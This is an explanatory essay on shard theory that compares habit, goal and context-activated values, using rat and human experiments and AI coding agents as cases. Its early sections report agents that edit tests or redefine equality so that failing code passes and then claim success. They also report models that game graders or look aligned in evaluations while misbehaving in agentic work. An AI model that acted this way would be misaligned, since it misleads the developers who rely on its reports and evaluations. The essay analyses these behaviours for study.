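# Contextually activated values as a middle ground between habit and goal

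## How reflexes, habits and goals are told apart

Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner set out in 2022, describes how values form in agents that learn from reward, including animals, people and many AI systems. According to the theory, reinforcement produces many separate values in an agent instead of one overriding aim. Each value becomes active in situations like those that formed it, and while active it steers the agent toward some result. The theory is therefore a middle ground between two more familiar explanations of learned behavior: habit, in which the agent repeats a response regardless of its result, and a single goal, which guides what the agent does in every situation.

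Reflex, habit and goal all look plausible as explanations of why AI coding agents sometimes cheat. A coding agent is a language model that works on software over many steps, reading files, editing them and running programs. Programmers check such work with tests, short programs that run the code and compare its results with the expected ones. When its code fails a test, an agent sometimes changes the expected result to match what the code produces, then reports that everything passes. To measure how often agents cheat, *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) set tasks that no honest solution could pass. It altered the tests to contradict the written description of the task, told the agents to follow the description and leave the tests alone, and counted every pass as cheating. OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 54% of the tasks in a version based on real software projects. Besides editing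 tests, some agents redefined what "equal" means in the program, so that every comparison came out true. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, still describes hard-coded answers and attacks on the tests as frequent in current agents.

The edit alone does not show why the agent made it. Perhaps a failing test triggers a routine that happened to be rewarded in training, and the agent has no representation of what the routine achieves. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a similar possibility, in which a model might mark every difficult test to be skipped without ever reasoning about how its work earns reward. Or perhaps the agent wants a high score from whatever grades it, in every setting, so that rewriting a test and flattering a user are two means to the same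 end. Between these, the agent may aim at a passing result, and look for another method if someone locks the test file, but have this aim only while it is working on code that has tests to satisfy. The aim would then have no effect on its answer when a user asks for advice about a divorce.

A *reflex* is a fixed response that an agent makes to a cue without representing what the response will bring about. Blinking at a puff of air is the usual example. A *habit* is a learned reflex that persists even when the agent no longer wants its usual result. An *outcome* is a state of the world that behavior may bring about, as distinct from the behavior itself. When an agent edits a test file to make the test suite pass, the outcome is the passing suite, not the edit. A *goal* is an outcome that an agent represents and will change its means to achieve when circumstances change.

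*Context* means the inputs that reach a computation at a given moment, including more than the surroundings. In *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, a review of experiments on rats, Bouton (2021) writes that context may include time, drug states, hunger, stress and the animal's other behavior. For a language model, context includes its instructions, the files it has opened and its own reasoning so far.

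In AI research, a *policy* is the mapping, learned in training, from what an agent observes to what it does. A *world model* is the part of an agent that predicts what will happen, including the effects of its own actions. An agent needs at least a crude world model to pursue a goal, because it cannot choose a new means without some prediction of where that means leads. A habit does not require a world model. All three readings of the coding agent are claims about what its policy contains.

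### What reinforcement strengthens

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward. The agent makes many attempts at a task and a scoring procedure gives each attempt a number. An algorithm then adjusts the agent's parameters, the numerical settings of its neural network, so that the actions in high-scoring attempts become more likely when similar inputs recur. In a basic policy-gradient method, one standard way of doing this, the adjustment is

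Δθ = α (R − b) Σₜ ∇θ log πθ(aₜ | xₜ)

θ stands for the parameters, πθ for the policy, xₜ for the inputs at step *t* and aₜ for the action the agent took at that step. R is the reward for the whole attempt, b is the usual reward for an attempt, and α sets the size of the update. The term after the summation sign is the direction of parameter change that makes that action more probable on those inputs. The update moves the parameters in this direction if R is greater than b, and in the opposite direction if R is less than b.

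Reward enters the formula only as a multiplier. The formula has no term for why the agent acted, so the update strengthens whatever computation produced the action. That computation may have been a direct link from "failing test" to "edit the test file", or a prediction that the edit would make the tests pass, combined with a preference for passing. Either one receives the same reward if it leads to the same edit.

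Coding agents are usually rewarded according to hidden tests run on their finished work. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, points out that training then reinforces any behavior that satisfies the tests, just as it would reinforce a real repair. Gui calls the resulting conduct a "learned shortcut", which sounds like a habit, but the same history of reward could just as well have produced a goal. Reward very probably contributes to this conduct. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) compared leading models on coding and other tasks and found that reinforcement learning for reasoning substantially raises the rate at which models exploit gaps in what a task literally asks for. That finding does not show whether reward strengthened a habit or a goal.

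Psychologists faced the same problem with animals. Edward Thorndike's law of effect holds that a reward strengthens the link between a situation and the response the animal made in it. Bouton notes that this remains an influential explanation of how habits form, but cannot be a complete theory of rewarded behavior. A rat that gets food by pressing a lever might be responding to the lever, or it might press because it expects and wants the food, and its behavior in ordinary training looks the same either way.

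### The outcome-devaluation test

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, found a way to separate habits from goals. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for one kind of food and received another kind regardless of what they did. In one experiment the two foods came on separate days, and in another they alternated strictly within each session.

Next, away from the lever, the experimenters made the rats averse to one of the foods. According to a later account, *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005), the rats had pressed for sucrose pellets, and the experimenters created the aversion by pairing the food several times with injections of lithium chloride, which made the rats ill. The experimental group learned to avoid the food that pressing had earned,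 while the control group learned to avoid the free food. Because both groups had been ill and had acquired an aversion, general malaise could not explain a difference between them.

Finally, the rats got the lever back in an extinction test, in which pressing it no longer produced anything. In both experiments, rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed less than control rats, which had an aversion to the free food. Further tests confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong, so weaker learning in the control rats can't explain the difference.

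This decline is fairly strong evidence that something in the rat connected the lever to that particular food and to the food's current value. The rats had never fallen ill after pressing the lever, and pressing brought no food during the test, so the illness could affect pressing only through such a connection. A bare link from lever to press doesn't contain that information. In the general procedure, called *outcome devaluation*, experimenters make an outcome worthless and then test whether the behavior that used to produce it declines.

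Withholding the food matters because a habit would also weaken if pressing kept delivering something disgusting. The rat would taste the pellet and press less the next time, without having represented the pellet in advance. Turner and Balleine (2023) saw this in the first experiment of *Stimulus control of habits*. Rats with an aversion to the sucrose pellets pressed about as much as the others in the extinction test, but pressed less when the pellets came back in a later session. In that session, the groups matched only in the opening interval, before the first pellet arrived.

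Psychologists usually take the absence of a decline as the mark of a habit, and a rat can reach this state through long practice. But this inference is much weaker than the one from a decline. Turner and Balleine object that it rests on failing to find a difference, and that a confused animal would also fail to show one. They add that illness may spoil the taste of a pellet while the rat is pressing to relieve its hunger, in which case the experimenter has devalued the wrong feature. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) make a related point about research on people. If the devaluation is too weak, goal-directed actions are mistaken for habits, because someone who still partly wants the outcome has a reason to keep working for it.

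Turner and Balleine looked for positive evidence that a cue controls the response. They trained rats with two signals, each indicating that a different lever would produce a reward. After devaluation, the rats kept pressing mainly the lever that matched the current signal, which a merely confused rat would not do. Anyone applying the test to a coding agent would need similar care, starting with a check that the agent had stopped valuing a passing result.

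### Sensitivity and breadth

A devaluation test in one setting measures how sensitive behavior is to its outcome in that setting. Repeating the test in other settings gives information about a separate property, breadth, which is the range of contexts in which whatever drives the behavior is active. The choice between "habit" and "goal" treats these two properties as one. It suggests that behavior is either insensitive to its outcome and tied to a cue, or aimed at an outcome and the same in every context.

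Experiments in rats that Bouton reviews give some support for the pairing. Rats practiced pressing a lever in one chamber until devaluation no longer affected their pressing. In a chamber that looked, smelled and felt different, the same rats' pressing became sensitive to devaluation again. Pressing that was still goal-directed in its training chamber stayed goal-directed in new ones. The habits therefore depended more on the training context than the goal-directed actions did. This is an empirical tendency in lever-pressing rats, though, and the definitions don't require it.

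Actions controlled by a signal can still depend on the value of the food they earn. Turner and Balleine describe a 1990 study by Ruth Colwill and Robert Rescorla in which two responses earned two foods, and a signal determined which response earned which. After the experimenters devalued one food, the rats used the signal to choose the response that would earn the other. In Turner and Balleine's own second experiment, the same rats worked for the same food under two signals. One signal accompanied reward every time it appeared, and the other only half the time. Devaluation did not detectably reduce pressing under the reliable signal, but it did reduce pressing under the unreliable one.

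That result does not demonstrate a value that exists only in some contexts. When pellets returned, the averse rats pressed less under both signals, so the aversion had persisted. Its influence on pressing differed between the signals only before the rats met the food again. But sensitivity to an outcome can evidently depend on context, which justifies treating the two properties separately. They combine in four ways, illustrated here with possible AI agents.

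| | Active in a narrow range of contexts | Active in most contexts |
|---|---|---|
| **Insensitive to the outcome** | A cue-bound habit: a failing test triggers an edit to the test file, even when passing gains nothing | A reflex or habit with a very common cue: the agent opens every reply with the same courtesy, whatever its effect |
| **Sensitive to the outcome** | **The combination that shard theory proposes:** faced with failing tests, the agent seeks a passing result by any means that works; elsewhere this aim plays no part | A single goal: the agent seeks a high score everywhere, by editing tests in one setting and flattering users in another |

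Breadth refers to the range of situations in which an aim is active, which can differ from the range in which the behavior appears. For example, a rat that wants food everywhere can press a lever only where there is one. Similarly, an agent that wants high scores everywhere will behave impeccably wherever that scores best. From the outside, it can look much like an agent whose aim is confined to coding, and this resemblance causes most of the difficulty in testing shard theory.

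The difference matters because developers test a model in some settings and release it into many others. In a 2025 paper that Zvi Mowshowitz discusses in *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues gave chat-style safety training to a model that had learned to cheat for reward. The model then behaved well in chat-like evaluations but stayed misaligned on *agentic tasks*, in which a model acts over many steps with tools. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) found a similar split at Anthropic. Their model would do serious harm for reward, yet appeared aligned in evaluations without a clear grader.

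Suppose a model behaves well in chat but tampers with tests when coding. If it seeks reward in both settings, its good conduct in chat is not reassuring, because it behaves well there only when nothing else earns more reward. Højmark and colleagues warn that such a model may score well on alignment evaluations by working out what the grader rewards. If the model has this aim only when coding, its good conduct in chat may be genuine and a fair guide to other chats, but it would be a poor guide to agentic work. Developers would have to examine that work separately and expect the agent to find new methods when they block the old one. If the tampering is just a habit, conduct in chat would still be a poor guide to coding, but the repair could be much simpler, and locking the test file might be enough.

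## The case for values that switch on in context and steer toward outcomes

Pope and Turner developed shard theory by thinking about people. In 2022 Pope was a computer science doctoral student at Oregon State University, and Turner was a postdoctoral researcher at the University of California, Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI). They wanted to explain how a brain that starts out with a few crude rewards, such as the taste of sugar, comes to care about friends or honesty. People were a natural starting point because, as Udell noted in *Shard Theory* (2022), an early overview, they were the only existing example of generally intelligent agents that learn by reinforcement.

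*The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), CHAI's short summary of Pope and Turner's essay, uses a friend's smile as its example. The smile activates the brain's reward circuitry, and the brain then strengthens the thoughts that led up to the smile, such as deciding to visit the friend or tell a joke. Over many such occasions, the strengthened thoughts become a *shard*, a lasting set of learned influences on decisions that grew from similar reinforcement events. The shard is active only in some contexts and is strongest in situations like the ones that produced it.

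### Three assumptions about the brain

Pope and Turner first assume that the circuits of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, start out random at the local level. Genes may determine which regions connect, but learning does most of the fine wiring. They infer that genes can't directly install a value such as fear of death. Genes would have to run a connection to whichever neurons will represent death, and those neurons probably differ from person to person because each person learns the concept separately. Turner compares this to the difficulty of finding the concept of a tree inside a trained neural network.

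The next assumption is that the brain constantly predicts what it will sense and think next, and corrects itself when a prediction fails. Machine-learning researchers call this *self-supervised learning* because the data themselves supply the right answers. This learning gives the person a world model.

Lastly, Pope and Turner assume that the brain does reinforcement learning and that genes specify the circuits that produce reward. *Credit assignment* identifies the thoughts and actions that led to a reward and strengthens them. They suspect that the inborn version of this process is crude and that people learn to do it better.

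The context that activates a shard is the set of inputs to its circuits. A brain circuit responds only to signals from other neurons, which may start in the eyes, in memory or in a train of thought. Someone in a lecture hall with no juice around can therefore start to want some after remembering a hot afternoon, and someone absorbed in a phone call may ignore a pouch of juice on the table.

### From grabbing juice to planning for it

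Pope and Turner use a story about a baby and a pouch of apple juice to illustrate how a value grows. They present it as speculation about mechanisms and, for simplicity, assume that genes supply a reward circuit that fires when the baby tastes sugar while hungry.

Eventually the baby gets a nearby juice pouch to her mouth. The sugar triggers reward, and credit assignment strengthens whatever she had just done. After some repetition she has a reflex: IF a juice pouch is in the center of view, THEN move an arm toward it. She has almost no world model at this stage, so she behaves the same way whether or not there is juice behind her. Udell's version uses a lollipop, and the trigger is a bright red disk in the middle of the visual field, so a red toy would presumably set off the same reach.

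Meanwhile, self-supervised learning is giving her a rough model of the room, including things she can't currently see. One day she happens to turn around while her model places some juice behind her. Seeing the pouch triggers the old reflex, and she drinks. Reward now strengthens the turn as well as the grab. The trigger for the turn is the representation "juice behind me", rather than anything in view, so the turn depends on what she believes about the room. In Udell's version, a baby's crying brings a lollipop close enough to set off the reach, and credit assignment strengthens both the crying and the reach. Chains like these make the behavior respond to more and more kinds of input.

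Over time the baby learns many such rules of thumb. She turns, crawls, points and pulls at the cupboard door, and the only thing these movements have in common is the concept of juice in her world model. She also learns to predict what her movements will do. A rule such as "IF this movement would bring a pouch into view, THEN make it" leads to reward, which strengthens the rule, and such rules develop into a crude ability to plan. Her history with juice can then influence which multi-step plans she chooses, including plans she has never tried.

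The reflex remains part of the grown child's juice-shard. Pope and Turner call such components *subshards*, and this one is "IF pouch in front of me, THEN grab." An adult may pick up a nearby glass of juice without thinking and later drive to the store for a carton. Both behaviors belong to one shard because both grew from rewards for drinking juice.

Shards therefore vary a great deal in sophistication, from little more than an IF-THEN reflex to an influence on long plans. The definition of a shard depends on its origin, so calling something a shard does not settle whether it steers toward an outcome. Turner writes that these computations "often" steer toward whatever reinforced them. A later section discusses criticism of the lack of a sharper definition. Shard theory competes with the habit account only where a shard has developed enough to respond to predicted outcomes.

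Even a shard of that kind is simple by itself. Pope and Turner deny that shards are separate subagents with their own world models and mental workspaces, and they estimate that most shards are optimizers only to the extent that a bacterium or a thermostat is one. A thermostat corrects the temperature without a model of the house, and a juice-shard can similarly influence an elaborate plan without containing a planner. The whole brain shares one world model and one planning process, and the shard only pushes that process toward plans that lead to juice.

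### Why the shard attaches to juice instead of reward

Pope and Turner think the baby is unlikely to have learned to value the firing of her sugar circuit, with juice as just one way to produce it, even though every sip that strengthened her behavior also set off that circuit. Credit assignment strengthens what took part in a decision, and her decisions before each sip involved juice, pouches and cupboards. She had no concept of the sugar circuit, so thoughts about setting it off played no part in those decisions and were not strengthened.

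Turner had argued for the general point earlier in 2022 under the slogan "reward is not the optimization target". In the policy-gradient formula, reward only scales the size of an update, and Turner claims that a trained agent will usually come to value things connected with reward in training, not reward itself. He defines a *reward optimizer* as an agent that reliably prefers reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward. Suppose a trainer presses a button whenever a robot puts trash in a can. The robot's thoughts about trash lead to the presses, so training strengthens those thoughts. If the robot later discovers what the button does, it can consider pressing it itself. But its existing values concern trash, so they give it no reason to choose a plan that puts no trash in the can.

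Pope and Turner use the same reasoning to explain why people rarely want to *wirehead*, or stimulate their reward circuits directly. An adult with a juice-shard can predict that a life attached to electrodes would contain little juice, so the shard makes them less likely to choose it. Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, objects that people constantly hack their reward systems with drugs, video games and social media. A theory of human values has to explain this behavior as well as the reluctance to wirehead. Turner partly agrees with Miller. He thinks most people, unless they were very hungry, would rather have the pleasure of pizza without the pizza than the pizza without the pleasure, which suggests that they value reward, or something close to it, at least weakly.

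A common objection is that training selects for high reward and should therefore produce agents that seek it. Turner replies that natural selection favored reproductive success, yet people do not make that their overriding aim. He adds that selecting for reward selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies it. If the goal in every training maze is the only red object, an agent that seeks red objects scores as well as one that seeks reward. Lawrence Chan, an AI researcher who wrote a critical summary of shard theory in 2022, answers that such stand-ins become rarer as training covers more kinds of task, so training should weed out the agents that pursue them. That seems right about the direction of selection, but it doesn't establish whether training ever reaches the result. Turner's example is wolves, which would be much fitter with sniper rifles but have no available mutations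 that would lead to them.

Turner also limits his argument to policy-gradient training. He agrees that a system designed to search for the actions with the highest predicted reward would pursue reward by construction. Some critics think people plan in roughly this way when a decision is important.

Another difficulty is that a language model has read about reward, and about AI systems that pursue it, before its reinforcement learning begins, whereas the baby's values form before she has any concept of reward. In *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target* (2025), Turner withdraws his earlier argument that thoughts about reward would arrive too late for training to strengthen them. He now thinks direct reward-seeking is more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicted that ordinary reinforcement learning would not produce a reward optimizer. As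 evidence, he cites an Anthropic experiment that tried to lead Claude in stages toward rewriting its own reward function. Claude did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

Turner also distinguishes reward-seeking from the test-editing that coding agents often do, since an agent can cheat to make tests pass without caring about the reward signal. A commenter on his essay takes a position closer to shard theory and suspects that o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, "wants" to solve the task only in certain coding contexts, and that this aim probably doesn't generalize beyond them.

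### How shards combine to choose a plan

Several shards are usually active at once. A baby who wants both the juice and a friendly adult can't go to both, and turning back and forth between them would get her neither. Pope and Turner describe the process that settles such conflicts as a kind of bidding. A *bid* is an active shard's learned influence on the planner, for or against a plan, based on what the world model predicts the plan will lead to. The term is a metaphor, and a shard needs no intentions of its own to bid.

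Pope and Turner give no formula for this process, and Chan noted that they make no specific claims about how the planner works, how much weight each shard has or how the bids add up. For the purpose of illustration, suppose they simply add up:

score(p, c) = Σᵢ aᵢ(c) · bᵢ(o(p))

Here p is a plan, c is the context, and o(p) is the outcome the world model predicts for the plan. aᵢ(c) is the activation of shard *i* in this context, a number between 0 and 1, and bᵢ is the shard's bid on the predicted outcome. The bid is negative if the shard opposes that outcome. The agent carries out the plan with the highest score.

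Suppose a toddler has a juice-shard and a company-shard. The juice-shard bids 10 on any outcome in which she drinks juice, the company-shard bids 8 on any outcome in which she plays with her grandfather, and each bids 0 on everything else. She usually drinks juice in the kitchen and plays with her grandfather in the living room, so the two rooms activate the shards differently. Today juice and her grandfather are both close by, whichever room she is in.

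| | Kitchen | Living room |
|---|---|---|
| Activation of the juice-shard | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Activation of the company-shard | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Score for getting the juice | 0.9 × 10 = **9.0** | 0.1 × 10 = 1.0 |
| Score for going to her grandfather | 0.3 × 8 = 2.4 | 0.8 × 8 = **6.4** |

She goes for the juice when she is in the kitchen and to her grandfather when she is in the living room, although each plan would lead to the same result from either room. Her choice changes because the juice shard is more active in the kitchen and the grandfather shard is more active in the living room, while each shard's bids on the outcomes stay the same.

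Suppose someone puts the kitchen pouch on a high shelf. Reaching for it no longer leads to juice in her world model, so that plan's score drops to 0, while climbing on a chair scores 9.0. A child with only a grabbing habit would keep reaching. If the first child has watched her brother empty the pouch, every plan for getting it scores 0, and she goes to her grandfather even though she is in the kitchen.

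The two rival accounts correspond to simpler versions of the formula. If the activations were the same in every context, the sum would always rank outcomes the same way, and the toddler would have a single goal in the sense of the single-goal account, however many ingredients went into it. If the bids applied to movements regardless of where they led, she would have a collection of habits competing for control. The shard account requires that activations depend on context and that bids depend on predicted outcomes.

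Instead of adding up bids, a brain could let only the strongest one win. In *The Hungry Brain*, Stephan Guyenet describes how a lamprey, a primitive fish, decides what to do. Each of several brain regions sends signals for one behavior, such as fleeing or tracking prey, and a structure called the striatum lets only the strongest through. This is good evidence that brains can settle conflicts by something like bidding. But the description doesn't require the regions to evaluate predicted results, so it fits competing reflexes just as well.

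The formula also treats the list of plans as given, but Chan points out that shards may affect which plans come up. If remembering the taste of juice has tended to lead to plans for getting juice, reward will shape the juice-shard to bring that memory to mind at useful moments. The shard has no special tendency to use tactics the brain has never tried, because it does not search for ways to influence planning.

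### Shards, subagents and options

The idea that a mind has many parts is much older than shard theory. Chan compares the theory with two more familiar pictures. In one, the agent is a single rational decision-maker that ranks possible worlds and searches effectively for the best one. In the other, the agent contains several *subagents*, each rational in that sense with its own ranking, and some procedure combines their demands. An interview with Pope on the podcast AXRP (2023) similarly contrasts an agent that coherently optimizes a utility function with a "mishmash of contextually activated desires".

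On Chan's reading, shards differ from subagents because they need not be rational and don't do their own planning. A baby's juice-shard might become active only when she sees one type of bottle, whereas a rational subagent that wanted juice would take an interest in other bottles too. Chan also thinks a baby with several shards may seem to behave irrationally, going back and forth between an interesting adult and the juice.

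Kaj Sotala, who had written a series of essays on models of the mind as many agents, replied that the contrast was overdrawn, because his subagents could also be inactive most of the time. They sent competing bids to a mechanism that chose among them, partly based on past reinforcement. He had also distinguished "goal-directed" subagents from "habitual" ones, which mostly carry out strategies that reward has strengthened. Chan accepted the similarity but found "habitual subagent" an odd phrase, since "agent" suggests a goal. Sotala admitted that he had gradually shifted to words like "subsystems" and "parts" for that reason.

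So the disagreement is smaller than the labels make it seem, and what remains is about where the planning happens. A full subagent could form its own plans against the others, including plans for times when it expected to be inactive. A shard resembling a thermostat could oppose another shard only by influencing the planner they share, and only while it was active.

The *options* framework of Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh (1999) is a formal tool in reinforcement learning that looks similar. An option is a package of behavior with three components, ⟨I, π, β⟩. I is the set of states in which the option may start, π is the policy it follows while running, and β gives the probability of stopping in each state. A household robot might have an option for leaving a room, which can start anywhere in the room, steers the robot to the door and stops in the hallway.

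The start condition resembles a shard's dependence on context, but an option controls behavior until it stops, whereas several shards can influence the same decision at once. A higher-level policy also usually selects among options to maximize total reward. The robot may have different routines in different places, including one for leaving the room, but they all serve the same objective. Shard theory makes the stronger claim that what the agent is trying to achieve can vary with context.

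### Nearby strangers and the sweets aisle

Juice is not a typical human value, and Pope and Turner then apply the account to altruism. They start from a thought experiment by the philosopher Peter Singer, in which you pass a child drowning in a shallow pond and can save the child by ruining an expensive pair of shoes. Most people would wade in, but few of them give the price of the shoes to save a child far away.

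On the shard account, the difference comes from the history of reinforcement. When an adult's help has made a child safe or happy, the two were usually face to face, and the reward was perhaps a smile. The resulting shard is most active in similar contexts. Knowing that a child is in danger somewhere activates it a little, and seeing the child activates it much more.

Rescuing a child from a pond is not a habit, because most rescuers have never done it before. They may wade in, hold out a branch or shout for a better swimmer, and they stop if the child climbs out unaided. The rescue also doesn't seem to come from a single goal that ranks a child's life above a pair of shoes, since that ranking would also favor donating to save a child. A defender of the single-goal account could reply that people may doubt their money will arrive, expect others to give, or care about being seen to help. Those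 doubts are reasonable in ordinary life, so the example fits the shard account but doesn't rule out a single goal. A better test would make the two kinds of help equally certain and private, and vary only how vividly people perceive the child.

Two shards in the same person can conflict, as when someone who wants to eat well takes the long way around a supermarket to avoid the sweets. At the entrance no sweets are in view, so the health-shard is active and the sweets-shard hardly is. The person's world model predicts that walking past the sweets will end with a bag of them in the cart, and the health-shard bids against that route. Chan uses a similar example, in which a concern for health steers a person away from a candy store and so keeps the desire for candy from activating. The avoided shard also goes without reinforcement, so it may weaken over time. Whether this process ends with one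 shard in control, or with all of them merged into a consistent whole, is a question for the single-goal account.

A pure habit can't easily explain why the shopper detours around the sweets aisle. The shopper avoids the aisle because of what would happen there, and would presumably take another route if the store moved its sweets. An agent with one stable ranking of outcomes has no obvious reason to detour either. If it preferred health to sweets, it could walk past the shelves and buy nothing, and if it preferred sweets, it would head straight for them.

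But the shopper might have a single goal, good health, along with a bad habit of grabbing sweets on sight. The detour would then be a sensible precaution against the habit. Watching what the shopper does in the aisle could rule this out. If the favorite brand is sold out and the shopper asks a clerk or tries another shelf, the desire for sweets also leads the shopper to adapt means to an outcome. The shopper would then have two outcome-directed values, active in different contexts, as shard theory proposes.

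The theory explains less about how values change through reasoning or instruction. *Shard Theory – Is It True for Humans?* (2024), which compares the theory with research in psychology and neuroscience, finds that its emphasis on context resembles some established forms of learning, such as conditioning, but that it neglects top-down influences, which may make value learning less local. A person who reads about how farms treat pigs may lose the desire for bacon at home, in restaurants and at a friend's house without a separate lesson in each place. Pope and Turner could answer that all these situations involve the same concept of bacon, so a change connected with that concept spreads to all of them. But the more often this happens, the less the contexts that activate a value will resemble the situations that formed it.

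### Inherited differences in values

Miller mainly objects to the assumption that the cortex learns from scratch. In October 2022 he argued that shard theory is close to a "blank slate" view of human nature and conflicts with research on *heritability*, the share of the variation in a trait across a population that is associated with genetic differences. He cited a 2015 review of twin studies, covering 17,804 traits and more than 14 million pairs of twins, which found an average heritability of 0.49. Growing up in the same family typically made little difference. By his account, political values are about 40% heritable, and studies have also found genetic influences on moral and religious values.

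Miller added that heritability often increases with age. For intelligence, it is about 20% in infancy and about 80% in adulthood. If genes supplied only a few simple reward circuits at birth and everything else came from experience, he would expect genetic influence to fade as people grew up.

Turner answered that a trait can be heritable without genes wiring it in directly. Mathematical ability is probably heritable, but he doubts that there is an inborn circuit for mathematics, which our ancestors had little need for. Genes might instead affect learning speed or the likely initial connections between neurons in brain regions that many people end up using for mathematics. He expects similar explanations for heritable biases and values. Pope roughly guessed that genes explain about half of the variation in a given trait, including values. He thinks shard theory is about how genes influence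 values and doesn't predict a particular level of heritability, though it probably rules out extreme genetic determinism.

Steven Byrnes, whose work on the brain strongly influenced shard theory, also sees no contradiction. In *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL* (Byrnes, 2023), he maintains that genes significantly predict personality even though people learn their goals and preferences from scratch during their lives. He proposes that the inborn reward system differs from person to person, and that people with similar ones tend to end up with similar ways of living but need time to find them. A sheltered child whose inborn rewards would make authoritarian ideas appealing can't adopt those ideas before hearing of them. On this explanation, heritability should indeed rise with age.

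These answers are good because heritability describes differences within a population and leaves open how genes produce them. Miller himself notes that behavior genetics has always been about explaining variation, not the mechanisms of development. But if shard theory is compatible with almost any level of heritability, the twin studies can't support it either.

Miller's broader complaint is harder to dismiss. He argues that evolution could produce animals' elaborate ways of avoiding death without locating a concept of death in the adult brain. Jumping spiders, for instance, have secondary eyes that detect predators approaching from behind. Turner agreed that evolution has shaped how people behave in dangerous situations. He denied only that genes can specify a circuit that fires exactly when a person is thinking about death. That claim is much narrower than the blank-slate view Miller set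 out to refute, and it is compatible with a good deal of inborn guidance.

Turner considers the assumption about the cortex important to his picture of people but not essential to the analysis of how shards work. If it were false, he would look for sources of values besides learning. The idea that values depend on context and steer toward outcomes could still be true, since an inborn value can do both. For example, an inborn fear of heights might be active only near an edge and lead a person to look for the stairs.

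## The case for learned habits alone

The baby in Pope and Turner's story starts with a reflex and ends up making crude plans to get juice. A defender of the habit account can accept the start of the story but reject the planning. On this view, the child keeps adding learned responses, each suited to its own cue, and never represents juice as something her actions will bring about. She seems to be seeking juice only because reward preserved the responses that led to it.

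A large stock of such responses can look purposeful. Suppose a woman drives to work through ten junctions and has two learned responses at each, one for when the usual road is open and one for when it is closed. The ten roads can be open or closed in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. Her 20 responses get her to work in all of them, provided that each detour rejoins the route before the next junction. An observer would see her change her route whenever a road was closed, yet none of the 20 responses represents the office. Only unusual conditions would reveal that she was relying on habits. She would have no learned response to a new kind of roadblock, and if her firm moved across town, she would keep driving to the old building.

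The same could be true of any agent whose training covered a field thoroughly. A coding agent that has met failing tests and locked files thousands of times could have learned a separate response to each, and switching methods would be one more habit. So observers shouldn't credit an agent with a purpose until it passes a test that habits would fail. Such a test has to put the agent in a situation for which it has no trained response. Outcome devaluation qualifies if the change in value is new to the agent, as it was for Adams and Dickinson's rats.

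Those rats passed, so habits can't explain all learned behavior. But a defender can still claim that behavior becomes habitual with enough practice.

### What practice does to rats

In 1982, Adams had some rats earn 100 pellets by pressing a lever and others earn 500. After he devalued the pellets, the rats that had earned 100 pressed less. The rats that had earned 500 pressed about as much as rats that still liked the pellets, so the extra practice had apparently stopped the pellets' value from affecting how much they pressed.

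*The Differential Effects of the Amount of Training* reports the same pattern in mice. After brief training, the mice pressed less on the lever that had earned the devalued reward, but after extended training they didn't.

The relation between practice and habit is less simple than these results suggest. Iguchi and colleagues (2017), in *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, tested groups of 10 or 11 rats after 2, 8 or 16 days on a schedule that rewarded a press about once a minute. Only the 8-day group was sensitive to devaluation. The 16-day result fits the habit account, but the rats trained for two days had little time to form a strong habit, and perhaps had not yet learned which food the lever produced.

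Having a choice also seems to protect against habit. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) cites research in which rats that could choose between responses while learning stayed goal-directed even after extensive training. The classic overtrained rat had one lever and one kind of pellet, so it is a poor model for an agent with many ways to act, which is the kind the three accounts mostly disagree about.

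### Failed attempts to produce habits in people

Everyday life seems full of habits. Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) describe a professor who heads for the doorway he has used for years, although he knows it recently closed for renovations. He changes course when he notices the mistake. In a field experiment that de Wit and colleagues describe, people who reported a strong habit of eating popcorn at the cinema ate stale popcorn there, but the habit had no such effect in a meeting room. The habit account predicts this result, because if the cinema triggers the eating, the quality of the popcorn should matter little.

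In the laboratory, however, only one study had shown that practice itself makes people less sensitive to outcomes. In 2009, Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues had 31 people press keys for two snacks, some for one day and others for three. Everyone then ate one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. The people with three days of practice kept pressing for that snack, while the others cut back. De Wit and colleagues made five attempts to produce an effect of this kind, the last two close copies of Tricomi's experiment.

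| Participants | Response and outcome | Amounts of training compared |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | Pressing a pedal to avoid an electric shock | 2 or 33 trials per cue |
| 72 | Pressing a pedal to avoid a loud noise | 4, 48 or 96 trials per cue |
| 43 | Pressing a key to win coins | 32 or 160 trials per cue |
| 64 | Pressing a key for M&Ms or corn chips | On average 1,897 or 8,642 presses |
| 51 | Pressing a key for M&Ms or popcorn | On average 2,105 or 11,407 presses |

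The experimenters devalued outcomes by, for example, disconnecting the electrodes from one wrist or announcing a stock market crash that had wiped out some of the coins. People adjusted well. In the shock experiment, they cut their responses by 74% on the disconnected side and by only 2% on the other side. Longer training made no reliable difference in any of the five experiments. The noise experiment came closest to showing one, but there the people with the most training were, if anything, more sensitive to the outcome than those with a medium amount.

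A defender of the habit account could reply that three days may be too short to form a habit, since people in one diary study took 66 days on average and as many as 254. Participants also kept responding somewhat for devalued outcomes, especially the snacks, so some habit may have been present all along. De Wit and colleagues add that healthy people may form habits in the laboratory but easily override them. That is plausible, but it is a large concession, because it means that a goal-directed process usually controls what people do.

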